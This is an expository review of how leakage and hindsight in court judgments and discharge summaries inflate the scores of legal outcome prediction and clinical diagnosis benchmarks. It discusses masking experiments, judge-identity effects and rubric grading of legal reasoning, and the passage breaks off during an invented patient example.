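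The misconduct study shows that scores can depend heavily on when the forecast is made. Scores barely moved when the researchers added background such as the lawyer's disciplinary history, but jumped when they added the codes staff had assigned to the allegations. Those codes exist before the decision to investigate, so a forecast made at that stage can legitimately use them. But they contain an official's reading of the complaint, and they aren't available to someone who is still deciding whether to complain.

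The largest test so far covers ordinary American lawsuits. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 states. At every filing, they made a new forecast of whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Settlements made up about a third of the sample, and a benchmark built from judgments would miss them.

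The researchers were unusually careful about timing. They excluded the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date, compared each case only with cases resolved before it began, and tested on the most recent fifth of the cases. The model's forecasts were right for 61 percent of documents, against 45 percent for always answering "settlement". A simpler version given only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party, reached 58 percent. When the full model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

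Lera and colleagues found that, among cases of the same final length, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew, even though later filings bring in the other side's answer and the court's interim rulings. If that held in Strasbourg, the government's reply might add little, and more of the drop in scores there would be due to leakage. This inference is loose because the courts are very different, and because Lera and colleagues reduce the text of each record to a small set of numerical features, which could easily lose what a lawyer would notice in a reply.

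### The US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court is the best court for this work because its briefs and argument transcripts are public and experts have coded its cases for decades. Ruger and colleagues had a statistical model and legal experts predict the outcomes of cases in its 2002 term before the rulings came out. The model used six facts about each case and got 75 percent of outcomes right, while the experts averaged 59 percent.

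Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the approach to nearly two centuries of decisions. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and correctly predicted the outcomes of about 70 percent of cases and 72 percent of the justices' votes. Their test data always came later than their training data, but their features included when the Court issued its decision, and a divided court may take longer. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, points out that including the decision date can be a kind of leakage, even though the input contains no text from the ruling.

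Stiglitz reran the older models on the term that began in October 2024 and compared them with his own model and with FantasySCOTUS, a website that collects people's predictions.

| Forecaster, October 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, all features | 68% | 75% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, only features known at argument | 68% | 73% |
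| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
| "Reverse" every time | 65% | 73% |

Removing the features that nobody knew at the time of argument lowered the Katz method's accuracy by two percentage points, about one case, to the same level as a rule that ignores the case. The Court chooses its own docket and mostly takes cases it is inclined to reverse, so an accuracy in the seventies is little evidence of skill.

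Stiglitz's 82 percent is more impressive, but it comes from 56 cases. His model got 46 right, and always predicting reversal would have gotten 41. The model's 95 percent confidence interval is about 70 to 90 percent, which includes the 73 percent baseline. The model correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances. The crowd had some advantages over the model, since people could read commentary and revise their predictions until shortly before the ruling.

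Most of the design prevents outcome leakage, but the feature extraction may not. The source documents are the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, which all predate the ruling. Stiglitz trained Llama 3.1 on the terms from 2010 to 2023. Meta released that open model in July 2024, before the test term opened. Stiglitz used frontier language models, which he does not name, to extract features from the filings, such as what was legally at stake. If their training data ran past the rulings, it may have included the outcomes, and their descriptions could lean towards the result, much as a judge's can. Repeating the extraction with a model from before October 2024 would settle whether they did. Stiglitz has also posted live forecasts for the following term, which avoid the problem as long as they appear before the rulings.

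His model makes its forecast when oral argument ends. Leaving out the argument lowered its accuracy by more than ten points for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and by almost nothing for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The justices' questions are legitimate evidence for a forecast made then, but a lawyer deciding whether to take a case to the Court would not have them yet.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the October 2025 term. They concluded that the usual metrics overstated the models' predictive ability, because much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court later resolved on narrow technical grounds.

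### Early information taken from late documents

Some recent benchmarks try to recreate the information available before a decision without documents from that time. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, the 2024 study of the Supreme Court of India, does this by using a program to pick out sentences from judgments in the ILDC collection according to their role in the judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored an F1 of 0.70 from the facts alone and 0.74 when it also had the statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments.

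All of those sentences come from the finished judgment, so the task is outcome classification. The kinds of information are realistic, but the Court selected what to include. Lawyers preparing an appeal can find hundreds of precedents that might apply, whereas the model received those the judges had thought worth discussing. The rise from 0.70 to 0.74 may therefore reflect better legal information, more hints about the result, or both.

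Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, come closer to isolating how much a court's findings of fact help a model predict the decision. They assembled 657 Chinese civil cases and asked language models whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. In one condition, the model read the claims and a list of the evidence, including the defendant's where there was any. In another, it read the claims and the facts as the judge found them. In a third, it first predicted the facts from the evidence, then used that prediction to decide the claims.

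GPT-4o judged 50.7 percent of claims correctly when given the evidence, 55.8 percent when given the judge's facts, and 51.5 percent when it predicted the facts first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8, 56.4 and 52.6 percent under the same three conditions. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 39 percent.

The judge's findings raised GPT-4o's score by 1 point in cases where the defendant had submitted evidence and by 11 points where the defendant had not. Claude's score rose by 5 and 7 points, respectively. If the findings helped mainly by settling which party to believe, the gains should have been larger where the parties had submitted competing evidence. So resolving disputes between the parties does not seem to be the main thing the judge's findings contribute, at least for these models.

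The drop of about five points is much smaller than most of the Strasbourg drops, but it doesn't measure how far scores fall on text written before the decision. Liu and colleagues had no access to the parties' filings. They used GPT-4o to extract the claims and evidence from the judgments, and legal experts discarded judgments that described the evidence too vaguely. The evidence lists therefore describe each exhibit as the court chose to record it after the trial, and hindsight may already have raised the score of about 51 percent.

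## What happens when outcome-revealing phrases are removed

A paired-text comparison requires documents from before the decision, and many courts do not release them. The UK Employment Tribunal publishes its judgments, but researchers have little access to workers' claim forms and employers' response forms. In July 2026, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues published *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, which describes a test that does not need these forms. They searched text taken from finished judgments for phrases that reveal the result, removed them, and measured how far a model's score fell.

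### The claims and their leaks

The tribunal benchmark described earlier has one outcome per case, but Watson and colleagues predict one per claim. A worker who recovers unpaid wages but loses a discrimination claim in the same judgment therefore counts as one win and one loss. Their corpus contains 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, according to *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, a set of slides by co-author Steffek (2026). Losses make up 48.8 percent of the claims, wins 39.5 percent and "other" 11.7 percent. "Other" covers interim results, such as permission to proceed to another hearing. Withdrawn and settled claims count as losses.

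The models' input for each claim was a description of it, typically four tokens long, and a summary of the facts of the case, typically about 80 tokens long. The models were trained on 32,030 claims whose outcomes a language model had labelled. A legal expert labelled the other 1,128 claims, which form the test set, after reading the full judgment for each.

A language model also wrote the inputs. Watson and colleagues say it was instructed to leave out outcomes, but the prompt that Xie and colleagues published for extracting facts from these judgments contains no such instruction. Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024), in *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, tested a similar prompt on 260 judgments and found the extracted facts accurate in 94 percent of them. They looked for errors and missing facts, so a summary that revealed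 the verdict could still pass.

Many summaries revealed the outcome. Two law PhD students read the same inputs as the models, predicted each outcome, and noted whether the text had already revealed it. They marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims, or 25.6 percent, as leaking the outcome.

Leakage in wording can be explicit or implied. Explicit leakage states the result, as in "judgment for claimant" or, from the students' guidelines, "was struck out". Implied leakage does not state the result but fits one outcome much better than the others. For example, the best phrase-based model treated "claimant failed to" as strong evidence of a loss. The guidelines told the students to mark a claim only if the text explicitly revealed the outcome, so the claims that count as clean can still contain implied leakage.

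### The leakage gap and the weights

Most of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on the leaking claims than on the clean ones. This leakage gap might arise because claims with leaking summaries are easier in general, but then a classifier that saw only single words should also have done better on them, and it scored 0.01 lower. Watson and colleagues explain this exception by noting that leaks usually take several words to express. That is plausible for "judgment for claimant" but less so for "struck out", where "struck" alone largely reveals the outcome.

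The best classifier that the researchers could inspect worked from three-word phrases, or trigrams. It represented each text by a TF-IDF value for every phrase, which is high when the phrase is frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. In its basic form:

TF-IDF = (occurrences in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the phrase)

A support vector machine then gave each phrase a weight for each outcome, much as in the 2016 Strasbourg study. Watson and colleagues had a language model flag the phrases that revealed an outcome, explicitly or by implication. It flagged 200, about 4 percent of the total.

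For every outcome, the flagged phrases were more likely than the rest to have extreme weights. For wins and losses, their weights were also more widely spread, while most ordinary phrases had weights near zero. The two groups looked more alike for "other" outcomes. A weight measures how much the classifier relies on a phrase when it appears, not how often it appears, so a heavily weighted phrase that occurs in five claims hardly affects the overall score.

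### Training on the leaks and removing them

Watson and colleagues ran three further experiments to measure how the 200 flagged phrases affected the score. They first trained a model on only those phrases. They then tested the original model with the phrases masked in the test claims only. Finally, they masked the phrases before training a new model from scratch. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is a calculation that assumes the test set has the same mix of outcomes as the whole corpus.

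| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trigram model, all phrases | 62.27 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |
| Flagged phrases removed at test time only | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases only | 56.07 |
| Language model shown examples | 54 |
| Two law PhD students | about 51 |
| Language model shown no examples | 47 |
| "Loss" every time | about 22 |

The model trained only on flagged phrases, with no other information about the dispute, achieves about 85 percent of the full model's improvement over always answering "loss". If the flagged phrases really are shortcuts, then shortcuts are enough to produce most of the score.

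Some claims that the students marked as clean may still leak the outcome. A model that got every leaking claim right and answered "loss" for all the others would have a macro-F1 of about 51, if the leaking claims had the same mix of outcomes as the rest. The model trained on flagged phrases scored 56, so the phrases probably also helped it with claims marked as clean. Either those claims contain implied leakage, or some flagged phrases carry information that a forecaster could legitimately use.

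Removing the phrases at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points, so the original model evidently relied on them a little when making its predictions. Removing them before training lowered the score by only 0.65 points, because the new model could rely more on other phrases that indicated the same outcome. A model can therefore get most of its score from the leaks alone, yet lose very little when they are removed, if the rest of the text carries much of the same information.

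### How precise the drops are

Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, although *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) had presented a method for calculating them. For a simple accuracy of around 62 percent on 1,128 independent claims, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 2.8 points, which is larger than either drop.

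The proper margin of error could be wider or narrower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends grouping related questions when computing standard errors, and comparing two models question by question. Grouping would probably widen the margin here, because claims from one judgment share the same summary of facts. Comparing the masked and unmasked models claim by claim would probably narrow it, because they must give the same answer to most claims.

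Macro-F1 is also sensitive to the rarest outcome, "other", which accounts for about 132 test claims if it is as common in the test set as in the corpus. Classifying three or four more of those claims correctly would raise macro-F1 by roughly 0.65 points, which is as much as it fell when the phrases were removed before training. The difference between 60.85 and 61.62 is also too small to mean much.

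This uncertainty barely weakens the researchers' main argument, since a true drop of three points would still leave a score close to 60. The six-point difference between the full model and the one trained on flagged phrases is also less likely to be noise. There are more serious doubts about the list of phrases.

### What the list catches by mistake

The audit flagged "unauthorised deduction from" as leakage, although the phrase is the legal name of a kind of complaint and a worker can use it on the claim form before any judge has seen the case. The model had given the phrase a large weight towards a win. Section 13 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in *Part II Protection of wages*, gives workers a "right not to suffer unauthorised deductions". The Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012) list 51,200 such complaints that tribunals accepted in a single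 year.

The type of complaint alone helps predict the outcome. Based on the Ministry's figures, excluding default judgments, tribunals upheld about 61 percent of the wages complaints they decided at a hearing, compared with 12 percent of race discrimination complaints. A model that had learned only this difference would predict some outcomes correctly without any outcome leakage.

A trigram is too short to distinguish phrases that reveal the outcome from those that don't, because the same three words can do either depending on the sentence. "She complained of an unauthorised deduction from her wages" reports an allegation, while "the employer made an unauthorised deduction from her wages" reports a finding. Similarly, "claimant failed to" can be followed by "attend the hearing", which the tribunal knew before it decided, or by "prove her case", which is the decision.

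Wrongly flagged phrases distort two of the experiments. They make the model trained on flagged phrases look more dependent on leaks than it is. They also make removing leaks seem to hurt performance more than it does, because some legitimate information is removed with them.

### What the list misses

Leaking phrases that aren't on the list have the opposite effect on the removal tests, because they stay in the text and keep the score higher. A judge can express the same finding in many ways, and a list of 200 phrases will not contain all of them, though a longer list might. But removing phrases cannot eliminate leakage from the judge's selection of facts.

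Two examples from Xie and colleagues show that the remaining facts can still hint at the outcome after such phrases are removed. In one, a business adviser successfully claimed a redundancy payment after his employers became insolvent. The summary gives his age (70), length of service (eight complete years) and weekly pay (£496), the three figures needed to calculate a statutory redundancy payment. A judge who had rejected the claim, for example because the adviser was not an employee, would have had less reason to work out these figures.

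In the other case, a lift engineer claimed unfair dismissal after his employer fired him for breaking safety rules during a rescue. The summary covers the complaint, his suspension, the investigation and the appeal, and mentions that both managers had reviewed the evidence. An employer would cite these steps to argue that a dismissal was fair, and the engineer lost. All these facts existed before the tribunal ruled, and a good forecaster would want to know them. Any hindsight would be in the choice of which facts to include, just as a case report can point to a disease through its choice of symptoms even after someone has deleted the diagnosis.

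The two examples show why a lot of leakage can remain even when deletion causes only a small drop, but they cannot establish how often this happens.

A test on other courts' documents gives a clearer case of a cue that survives deletion. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) masked the names of the answers in decisions from five European countries. Most of the tasks were to identify the type of court or document, and the answer was often printed in the text. In the Dutch task, models had to tell court rulings from advisory opinions. With the names masked, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points.

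Judging by its score, Claude did not need the leak. But every advisory opinion in the set came from the office of the Procurator General, and that office's name remained in the document's metadata after masking. Ovcharov concludes that the models whose scores hold up after masking rely on that name. The size of the drop in score therefore depends on the model as well as the text. Watson and colleagues tested removal on only one type of model, a phrase counter trained on thousands of cases, and a large language model's score might fall more or less on the same claims.

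### The comparison with law students

The law students scored about 51, below the model given only the flagged phrases, although they had read the same leaks and marked the explicit ones. Watson and colleagues write that every model beat this human benchmark, but they report a lower score, 47, for the language model without examples.

They rightly do not take the result as evidence of better legal reasoning. The classifier was trained on 32,030 labelled claims, which gave it many examples of how these summaries read when a claim succeeds or fails. The students' guidelines allowed about a minute and a half per claim.

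The metric may also have lowered the students' scores. In the earlier benchmark, the experts had higher F1 scores than any model on outright wins and on losses, but scored zero on "other", the rarest outcome. A person can't easily guess from a short summary whether a judgment settled the claim or only a preliminary issue, but a classifier can learn the stock wording of preliminary hearings.

### Whether the remaining signal is legitimate

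Watson and colleagues conclude that finished judgments are still usable for prediction research if researchers audit them for leaks. They write in the abstract that models can extract "useful predictive signals" after the removal, and the score of 61.62 supports this, at least for test claims from the same kind of text. Elsewhere they call what remains "genuine legal signals", and Steffek tells his audience that "shortcut learning can be remedied". The experiments support neither of these stronger statements, because the remaining score could come from the merits of the claims, the type of claim, the judge's selection of facts, or leaks that the audit missed.

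Information without hindsight can improve predictions even if it has nothing to do with the merits of a case. For example, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026, *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*) improved predictions for the same tribunal with a model that took the judge's identity into account.

Without any new documents, researchers could also score the retrained model separately on the leaking and the clean claims. If it still did much better on the leaking ones, the list probably omits some of the cues that the students noticed. Checking whether hindsight influenced which facts were included is harder, and would require at least a sample of the original claim forms and employers' responses.

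## Why predicting a decision correctly need not involve legal reasoning

Researchers could build a tribunal benchmark free of hindsight if they obtained the original claim forms and the employers' responses. A model that scored well on it would be good at forecasting the tribunal's decisions, but it might do so without weighing any legal arguments.

Critics make two separate complaints about these benchmarks. The first is leaking inputs, where the case text contains information that nobody had before the decision. The second is the wrong target, where predicting the outcome correctly, even without leaked information, is poor evidence of the ability the designers want to measure.

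The text of French appeals can leak the outcome. Sulea and colleagues reported accuracies of 97 percent and more on rulings of the Cour de cassation, one of France's highest courts. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, points out that this court introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower ruling. A program can therefore identify the result from this wording alone, without any legal reasoning.

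In the 2019 Strasbourg study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, one model saw only the judges' surnames and predicted decisions correctly 65 percent of the time. The Court assigns judges before it rules, so a forecaster could legitimately use their names once they are known. But the names contain no facts or law, so predicting from them does not test legal reasoning. Using earlier documents would fix the French test, but it would not stop a model from relying on surnames.

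### Forecasting without the merits

Asylum decisions in the United States depend heavily on who makes them. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) cites the 2007 study *Refugee Roulette*, which reported that women judges granted asylum in 44 percent more cases than men did. Applicants also won asylum more often before judges who had worked for a nonprofit organisation or a private immigration firm.

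Models can predict decisions using information other than the legal grounds. Zambrano describes an experiment by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted asylum decisions better than the legal grounds did. When they kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 percent. The model could improve without a better grasp of asylum law because these judges were easier to tell apart. Medvedeva and McBride report accuracy of up to 79 percent for Chen and Eagel, who included weather and news trends among their inputs.

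Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases between two judges who would decide 30 of them differently. A predictor given the facts and the law, but not the judge, would average at most 85 correct predictions, because it could get the 70 cases on which the judges agree and half of the other 30. A predictor also given the judge in each case and how that judge tends to rule could get all 100. Any reliable improvement beyond 85 therefore comes from information about the judges.

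### What a human rights model looks at

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* examines which parts of a case a model relies on. Santosh, Xu and colleagues worked with Oana Ichim, an expert on the Court, and used two existing datasets of about 11,000 cases each. One task was to predict whether the Court had found any violation, and another was to predict which articles of the Convention it found the state had violated.

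They first looked for cues with no legal bearing on the complaint. They trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from words, removed the words the trees had used, and repeated the process. Ichim then sorted the removed words into legally relevant ones and distractors. The team also treated the respondent state and text length as distractors.

Some of the cues the researchers found were plain leakage. In the any-violation dataset, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications labelled "no violation". The facts in those decisions nearly always open with a sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In judgments, that information appears in the "Procedure" section, which the dataset omits. The word "represented" therefore revealed the document type, and inserting it into the facts of a violation case could flip a model's answer.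 Paragraph numbers also revealed the type, because they start lower when no "Procedure" section comes first. Deleting the numbers from only the test cases reduced the original model's macro-F1 from 81 to 51.

The respondent state is known from the day of the application, so using it to predict the outcome isn't leakage. A model that has learned that the Court often rules against a certain government may forecast well, but a judge isn't allowed to find a violation for that reason.

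To suppress the distractors, the team added small classifiers that tried to guess each distractor from the model's internal representation of the case. They then trained the part of the model that builds this representation to lower the following quantity:

outcome error − Σ λₖ × (error in guessing distractor k)

Because of the minus sign, a representation scores better when the outcome is easy to predict from it and the distractors are hard to predict. Each λₖ is the weight on distractor k.

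The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a model's answer, then added up the scores by paragraph. If an expert had marked six paragraphs of a case as relevant, the researchers took the model's six highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many the expert had also marked. The table gives this overlap as a percentage, next to macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

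| Model | Any violation: overlap | Any violation: macro-F1 | By article: overlap | By article: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | 28.22 | – | 36.65 | – |
| Original model | 29.73 | 81.23 | 40.10 | 58.80 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 82.67 | 41.93 | 58.35 |
| State, length and distractor words also suppressed | 34.48 | 81.53 | 45.95 | 58.06 |

On the any-violation task, the original model's agreement with the expert was above chance by an amount well within the standard error of about three points, yet its macro-F1 was 81. Suppressing the distractors raised the agreement by about five points but barely changed the prediction scores. A developer could not have told from macro-F1 alone which model relied more on the relevant facts.

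The overlap figures are rough. The samples were small, and nobody has measured how closely two experts would agree on which paragraphs are relevant, so the highest achievable overlap is unknown. For the by-article task, the annotators marked passages that pointed to an allegation, which may not be the passages that decided it. Researchers also still disagree about how to attribute an answer to particular words.

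A model can also use the right paragraph without reasoning about it. Ichim observed that the Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it finds none. Hindsight may therefore have shaped the legally relevant paragraphs more than the rest of the text.

### Rejected claims

A model can also score well by recognising the subject matter of a case. In the usual by-article task, the label for each article is 1 if the Court found a violation and 0 if it did not. A 0 can mean either that the applicant invoked the article and lost or that the applicant never invoked it. Most articles never come up in most cases, so a model can do well by recognising that a case about a prison cell belongs under Article 3 and guessing that the applicant won.

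Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated the two situations. They extracted the applicants' claims from Strasbourg judgments and trained one classifier to find violations and another to find rejected claims. The best simple classifier for violations used BERT and had an F1 of 75.06. The best one for rejected claims used LEGAL-BERT and had an F1 of 10.09, below the 11.12 of random guessing. With the language models swapped, the scores were 74.85 for violations and 6.62 for rejected claims.

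A trained classifier's loss to random guessing is less bad than it sounds, because a random guesser answers "rejected" often enough to catch many of the rejections, while a trained classifier seldom gives such a rare answer. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the data contained more rejected claims (1,197) than upheld ones (1,031), yet the simple classifiers identified no rejections correctly.

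Valvoda and colleagues suggest that rejections are harder to predict because of how courts use precedent. The Court can often uphold a claim by saying that the case resembles an earlier one, but to reject a claim it usually has to explain which facts make the case different. If they are right, the models did worst where the task required the most legal reasoning, even though their input came from finished judgments and may have contained hints about the outcome.

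The researchers then built a model that predicts separately whether the applicant would invoke an article and whether the claim would succeed:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation, if claimed))

The formula's F1 on rejected claims was 24.01, more than double the previous best. Valvoda and colleagues do not credit it with learning any law. Claims and violations are both fairly easy to predict, and the formula identifies rejections from the difference between the two predictions.

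Santosh and colleagues told a model which articles the applicant had invoked, and it scored a macro-F1 of 68.23. The score fell to 58.95 when they counted as negatives only the articles that the applicant had invoked without success. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) compared the precedents that models and judges rely on. The models predicted outcomes reasonably well but used precedent differently from human judges.

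### One model per judge

Zambrano directly tested the influence of individual judges in French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors for judges to consider but does not say how to weigh them, so judges have wide discretion. The data contain 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases. The mother got residence in 67 percent of rulings, the father in 22 percent, and the parents shared it in the rest. French law forbids using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms.

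Thirteen presiding judges had each ruled on more than 300 children. Zambrano trained a specialist model on each judge's past rulings and a generalist model on 11,975 rulings by everyone else, using three standard machine-learning methods. The inputs were categories such as what each parent had requested, where the child wanted to live, and whether there was a history of abuse.

The abstract compares a specialist's macro-F1 of 92.85 with the generalist's 82.63, but those scores come from different cases and methods. The 92.85 comes from 63 test rulings by one judge. In a second run, with differently balanced training data, the generalist outscored that judge's specialist on the same rulings, 88.59 to 86.54.

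Comparing the specialist and the generalist on each judge's own cases is fairer. The specialist did better for all 13 judges with random forest, and for 9 of 13 with each of gradient boosting and a support vector machine. On average, it led by about 5 points with random forest, 3 with gradient boosting and 6 with the support vector machine.

Even this lead may be inflated. Each test set holds a fifth of a judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child rather than by family. Siblings usually share their circumstances and often the outcome, so a specialist may have trained on one child and been tested on a brother or sister. The generalist did not have this advantage on the specialists' cases. A specialist can also learn about the families and customs of one court, and any resulting gain in accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the judge.

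Zambrano intended to use only information available before the ruling, but the language model Llama 3.3 extracted it from the judgments, so a category such as "parental fitness" may record what the court concluded. The generalist's random forest hardly used this kind of information, though. Removing everything about fitness, abuse, neglect and addiction left its score practically unchanged (0.79 before, 0.80 after), while removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes cut it to 0.61. French courts may grant only what a party has asked for, so the requests are a legitimate and powerful cue. A model can use them without considering which home would be better for the child.

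### The dispute over explanations

Some legal scholars think findings like these show that outcome prediction misses what matters in law. A court has to justify its decision by connecting the facts to legal rules, and the losing party can challenge that justification. Bex and Prakken conclude in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that any useful information a judge gets about a case from a predictor comes from its explanation, not its prediction.

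Bex and Prakken's argument depends on the difference between a class of cases and a single case. Suppose 80 percent of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If all we know about a man is that he is called Giovanni, 80 percent is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian. Once we learn that his surname is Dutch, it no longer is. Similarly, a judge always knows far more about a case than a predictor's success rate, so that rate is not a sensible estimate of whether the prediction is right in that case. The judge can, however, check reasons against the file. Bex and Prakken add that if every judge followed the same predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100 percent, whether or not the decisions were legally right.

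Medvedeva and McBride argue that the need for explanation depends on the user. They consider a legally grounded explanation essential if a system replaces a judge or advises someone without a lawyer. If the user is a lawyer, they consider an explanation desirable but not essential, because lawyers should supply their own. In 2023 they knew of no system whose explanations were grounded in law, concerned future judgments and had passed a suitable test of soundness.

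A legal realist would reply that forecasting is part of a lawyer's job. A client deciding whether to settle wants to know what this judge is likely to do. A lawyer who knows that the judge rarely orders shared residence, but doesn't say so because no legal reason explains it, gives worse advice. On this view, what moves judges is an empirical question, and a model that identifies it has learned something true about courts. Aletras and colleagues supported realism with a flawed comparison, but the asylum and custody studies are better evidence for it.

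Bex and Prakken accept that someone betting on many cases would do well to use a predictor, much as a bank lends according to the repayment rates of whole groups. They would not object in principle to judges relying on predictions if the legal system aimed to minimize errors in the long run and if someone had shown that predictors achieve this. But they believe that most legal procedures aim instead at justice in the individual case.

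The two sides are largely talking about different abilities. The judge's name is fair evidence on a test of forecasting but a shortcut on a test of legal judgment. Legal realism does not make outcome prediction a valid test of legal judgment, because the more the outcome depends on who decides, the less a correct prediction shows about the predictor's grasp of the law. Explanations can also mislead because, as Medvedeva and McBride note, a system can produce a legal justification after the fact that does not describe how it reached its prediction.

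### Grading the argument

Bex and Prakken wanted legal experts to rate the explanations directly, as doctors rated the advice of MYCIN, an early medical expert system. Recent benchmarks do this at scale. An expert typically writes a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a language model checks each answer against it.

A model can grade answers about as consistently as experts do. In *PRBench* (2025), o4-mini and human experts judged whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. The model agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.603) about as much as the experts agreed with each other (0.589). Other benchmarks divide the score so that a correct verdict reached by luck counts for less. *PLawBench* (2026) separately scores the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes in its case analyses, and in *LexRubric* (2026) the grading model checks each small rubric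 item independently.

Such a test still depends on the court's outcome if its rubric comes from the judgment. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash built the rubric by extracting a tree of legal issues from each judgment, and the researchers corrected the 300 test examples by hand. A grading model then checks whether an answer mentions each issue and reaches the correct conclusion on it. This rewards far more than a bare verdict, but the rubric counts only the court's conclusions as correct. An answer that argues well for the losing side would therefore lose points on every issue where the court disagreed.

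Using the judgment's own statement of facts as the question would make the problem worse. The court included those facts because they bear on the issues it decided, so they would help a model guess which issues the rubric lists.

Exams can avoid this problem because the examiner writes the case, so no court needs to have ruled on it. *BenGER* (2026) grades language models' answers to German legal problems against a reference solution on ten dimensions, including how well they apply the law to the facts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four language models grade magistrate-level answers against official rubrics. Neither benchmark needs a court judgment as its answer key, but an examiner who based a problem on a real case could still bring the court's view into the reference solution.

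A reference solution is also only one person's answer. German examination law forbids marking a solution as wrong if it is defensible and well argued. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public law exams, instructs its three grading models to credit legally sound departures from the reference. It is unclear whether language models can do this reliably. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, found that a rubric written for the specific task improved agreement between model and human graders the most. But as of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that tested a grader on defensible alternative solutions.

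Human marks are also an unreliable standard for this. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script using the model solution. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

Published dissents provide material for the missing test of whether a grader measures the quality of legal reasoning. Researchers could rewrite the majority's argument and the dissent as exam answers of similar length, then have both the grader and lawyers who do not know the result mark them. If the lawyers found the two equally sound but the grader consistently preferred the majority's, the grader would be rewarding agreement with the court.

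## Diagnosis cases written after the diagnosis was known

Medical cases usually have a more objective correct answer than legal ones. Whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung does not depend on which doctor was on duty, so a correct diagnosis is better evidence of skill than a correctly predicted ruling. But most case descriptions come from discharge summaries or published case reports, which doctors write once they know what was wrong, so the descriptions have the same weakness as a court's statement of facts.

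### From hospital record to test case

In an emergency department, a triage nurse first records the patient's main complaint and vital signs and decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor. Doctors then ask about the illness, examine the patient and order tests. When the patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which retells the illness from the beginning and gives the final diagnosis.

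*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) describes how designers turn these records into tests. They take the history from the discharge summary, often have a language model rewrite it as a short account of the patient before arrival, and discard accounts that name the diagnosis. The model under test reads the account, orders examinations and then commits to a diagnosis. The benchmark can return the recorded result of any examination the hospital carried out, and a second model, the simulator, makes up results for the others.

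Hindsight can enter this process at three points. The account of the illness may contain details the writer included because of the diagnosis. The simulator usually works from the discharge history as well, so the same details can shape the results it makes up. Designers also often give the simulator the final diagnosis. In the AgentClinic benchmark, however, the model playing the patient knows the symptoms but not the diagnosis, and the MIMIC-CDM benchmark returns only recorded results.

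An invented patient shows how the first of these can work. The triage record might read:

> Man, 54. Short of breath. Pulse 112, blood pressure 128/76, pain 4 out of 10. History of high blood pressure.

An account based on his discharge summary might read:

> A 54-year-old man developed sharp chest pain on breathing in, nine days after a long flight. His left calf had been swollen since the weekend.

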